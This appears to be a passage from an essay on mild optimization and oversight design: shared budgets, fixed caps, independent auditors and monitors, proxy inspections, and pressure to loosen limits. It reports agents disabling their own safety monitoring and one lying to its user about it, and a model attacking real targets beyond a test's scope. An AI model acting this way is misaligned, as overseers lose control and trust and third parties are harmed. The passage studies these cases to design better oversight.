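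*Mild optimization* suggests that when one system builds another, the second system's optimization should count as part of the first's, so a mild optimizer may only build other mild ones. An operator can do this roughly by applying one limit to the agent and everything it starts, such as a shared budget of scored attempts. If an agent with a budget of 64 attempts starts four helpers, they share the 64 instead of getting 64 each. This works only for programs the operator can see.

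### The case for letting the system decide

Giving the system no say at all, as these arguments might suggest, also has drawbacks. If an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would soon be approving requests without reading them properly. At σ = 0.5, each review is worth only 0.004 to the system, and reviewing could easily lose more value than it saves.

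The system may also have more information about the job than an overseer does. An agent that has just read a project's files may have seen that another team uses the build cache, which an overseer would not learn from a weekly report. If the agent notices halfway through a job that the scoring program is broken, it can stop searching within seconds. A mentor can supply some of this caution when the agent asks for help, but the agent still has to decide when to ask.

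People also make mistakes that a system could correct. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Most of these advantages come from the system being more cautious than its limit requires, while the incentive problems arise when it can be less cautious.

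### What agents did in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI said that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One of them falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

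Letting a system set its own level of caution is risky whether or not the agents meant to evade monitoring. If they did, they are not fit to set their own limits. If they were only too eager to finish the job, an ordinary instruction can lead them to loosen a limit without anyone intending it, since few instructions list the safeguards that must stay in place.

Another case shows that accurate information may not make a system cautious. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)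 found that in later simulated replays, telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies. As with o3's kernel, a model could give the right answer about an action and still take it. An operator therefore cannot rely on a system's answers about caution to judge whether it would set its own caution well.

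These cases do not show how often a deployed system would misjudge its own limit. The institute had turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against misuse were off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often said they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real work.

### Dividing the decision

Designers can let the system make part of the decision, most simply by setting a fixed cap and letting the system choose any level up to it. If the base policy fails at most 0.1% of the time and the cap is q = 0.1, the failure rate stays at or below 1% whatever level the system picks. The system must not be able to change the cap. In best-of-n sampling, a separate server could draw and score the candidates, so that the agent could request fewer than the maximum but never more. If the agent maintained the code containing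 the cap, the same reading of instructions that weakened OpenAI's monitoring could weaken the cap.

A fixed cap is too strict for some jobs, so designers may also let the system request a looser limit. The system can then tighten its limit freely but needs approval to loosen it. If it asks in 5% of its 2,000 daily decisions, reviewers need about 17 hours a day instead of the 333 needed to review every decision. Any tightening should expire at the end of the job. Otherwise the system would need approval to return to its normal level, and one false alarm could leave it imitating the base policy for weeks. Tightening also needs some checking, because weaker optimization was not always safer in the tests behind a safety filter. Approval is an imperfect safeguard because the system writes the request and so influences what the reviewer knows.

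Designers can reduce that influence by giving the evidence to separate auditors. The auditors would choose which decisions to check, collect the logs from a machine the agent cannot alter, and calculate the level themselves. OpenAI has built part of this arrangement for a model that works on long tasks. It describes a monitor that follows the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user. This makes cheating harder to hide, though the evidence still comes from the model's behaviour.

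An outside party would be more independent than the company, but it can only judge what the company gives it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. If a limit depends on outside tests, it should stay where it is when a test is missing.

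People can also change what the system optimizes instead of how hard it optimizes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a person inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the robot's proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off. In the worst case, the robot could sacrifice a great deal of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the score before the first inspection, so the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

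The prospects improve if the robot reduces the features left out of the proxy only to free resources for those included. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people should then choose as the proxy the features where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. Close enough to the starting point, any increase in that proxy also increases true value.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how close is close enough. The true value is happiness plus beauty, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. Suppose the world starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, and the robot moves one unit of resources a day from beauty to happiness:

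| Day | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 7 | 3.46 | 3.17 | 6.63 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

People who inspect weekly can stop the robot or give it a new proxy close to the best point, but if they inspect monthly, all the beauty is gone before they arrive. If the robot worked ten times as fast, even weekly inspections would be too late. People who can update the objective therefore still need a limit on optimization, because it gives them time to notice that the proxy needs changing.

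The model also assumes that the robot accepts each new proxy. A capable system pursuing its current proxy would expect a replacement to lower its score on that proxy, so it would have a reason to keep people satisfied with the current one. Regular inspections work best when someone other than the system reports what has changed.

### Pressure on the people in charge

An honest overseer may still loosen a limit too far, because the benefits show up sooner than the harms. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 decisions a quarter, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, and the overseer loosens the limit, which improves results but doubles the risk. There is a 94% chance that the next quarter brings better results and no disaster. If the overseer does the same every quarter for a year, the risk per decision ends up at 16 times the original, but there is still a 41% chance that no disaster has happened.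 Each good quarter also makes it harder for a cautious colleague to object.

Operators do sometimes tighten the limits on a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using a long-running model had seen failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the company also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. In the first case, OpenAI acted after it had seen failures, whereas the pressure to loosen limits is strongest when there have been none.

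An operator can resist pressure to loosen the limits by writing down in advance what evidence each step requires, and by giving the decision to someone whose targets do not depend on the agent's output. A single company may still find this hard to keep up if its competitors loosen their limits and gain customers.

Companies could ease that pressure by agreeing on a shared series of limits on what their models can do. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This would apply to whole companies the same kind of rule that loosens a limit after clean audits. The burden of proof would be on any company that wanted to go further, and no company would fall behind its competitors by waiting.

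Companies that agreed to limit what their models can do would still need separate limits on how hard operators make those models optimize. A model could fall under the same capability limit whether it gives its first answer or chooses the best of 1,000.
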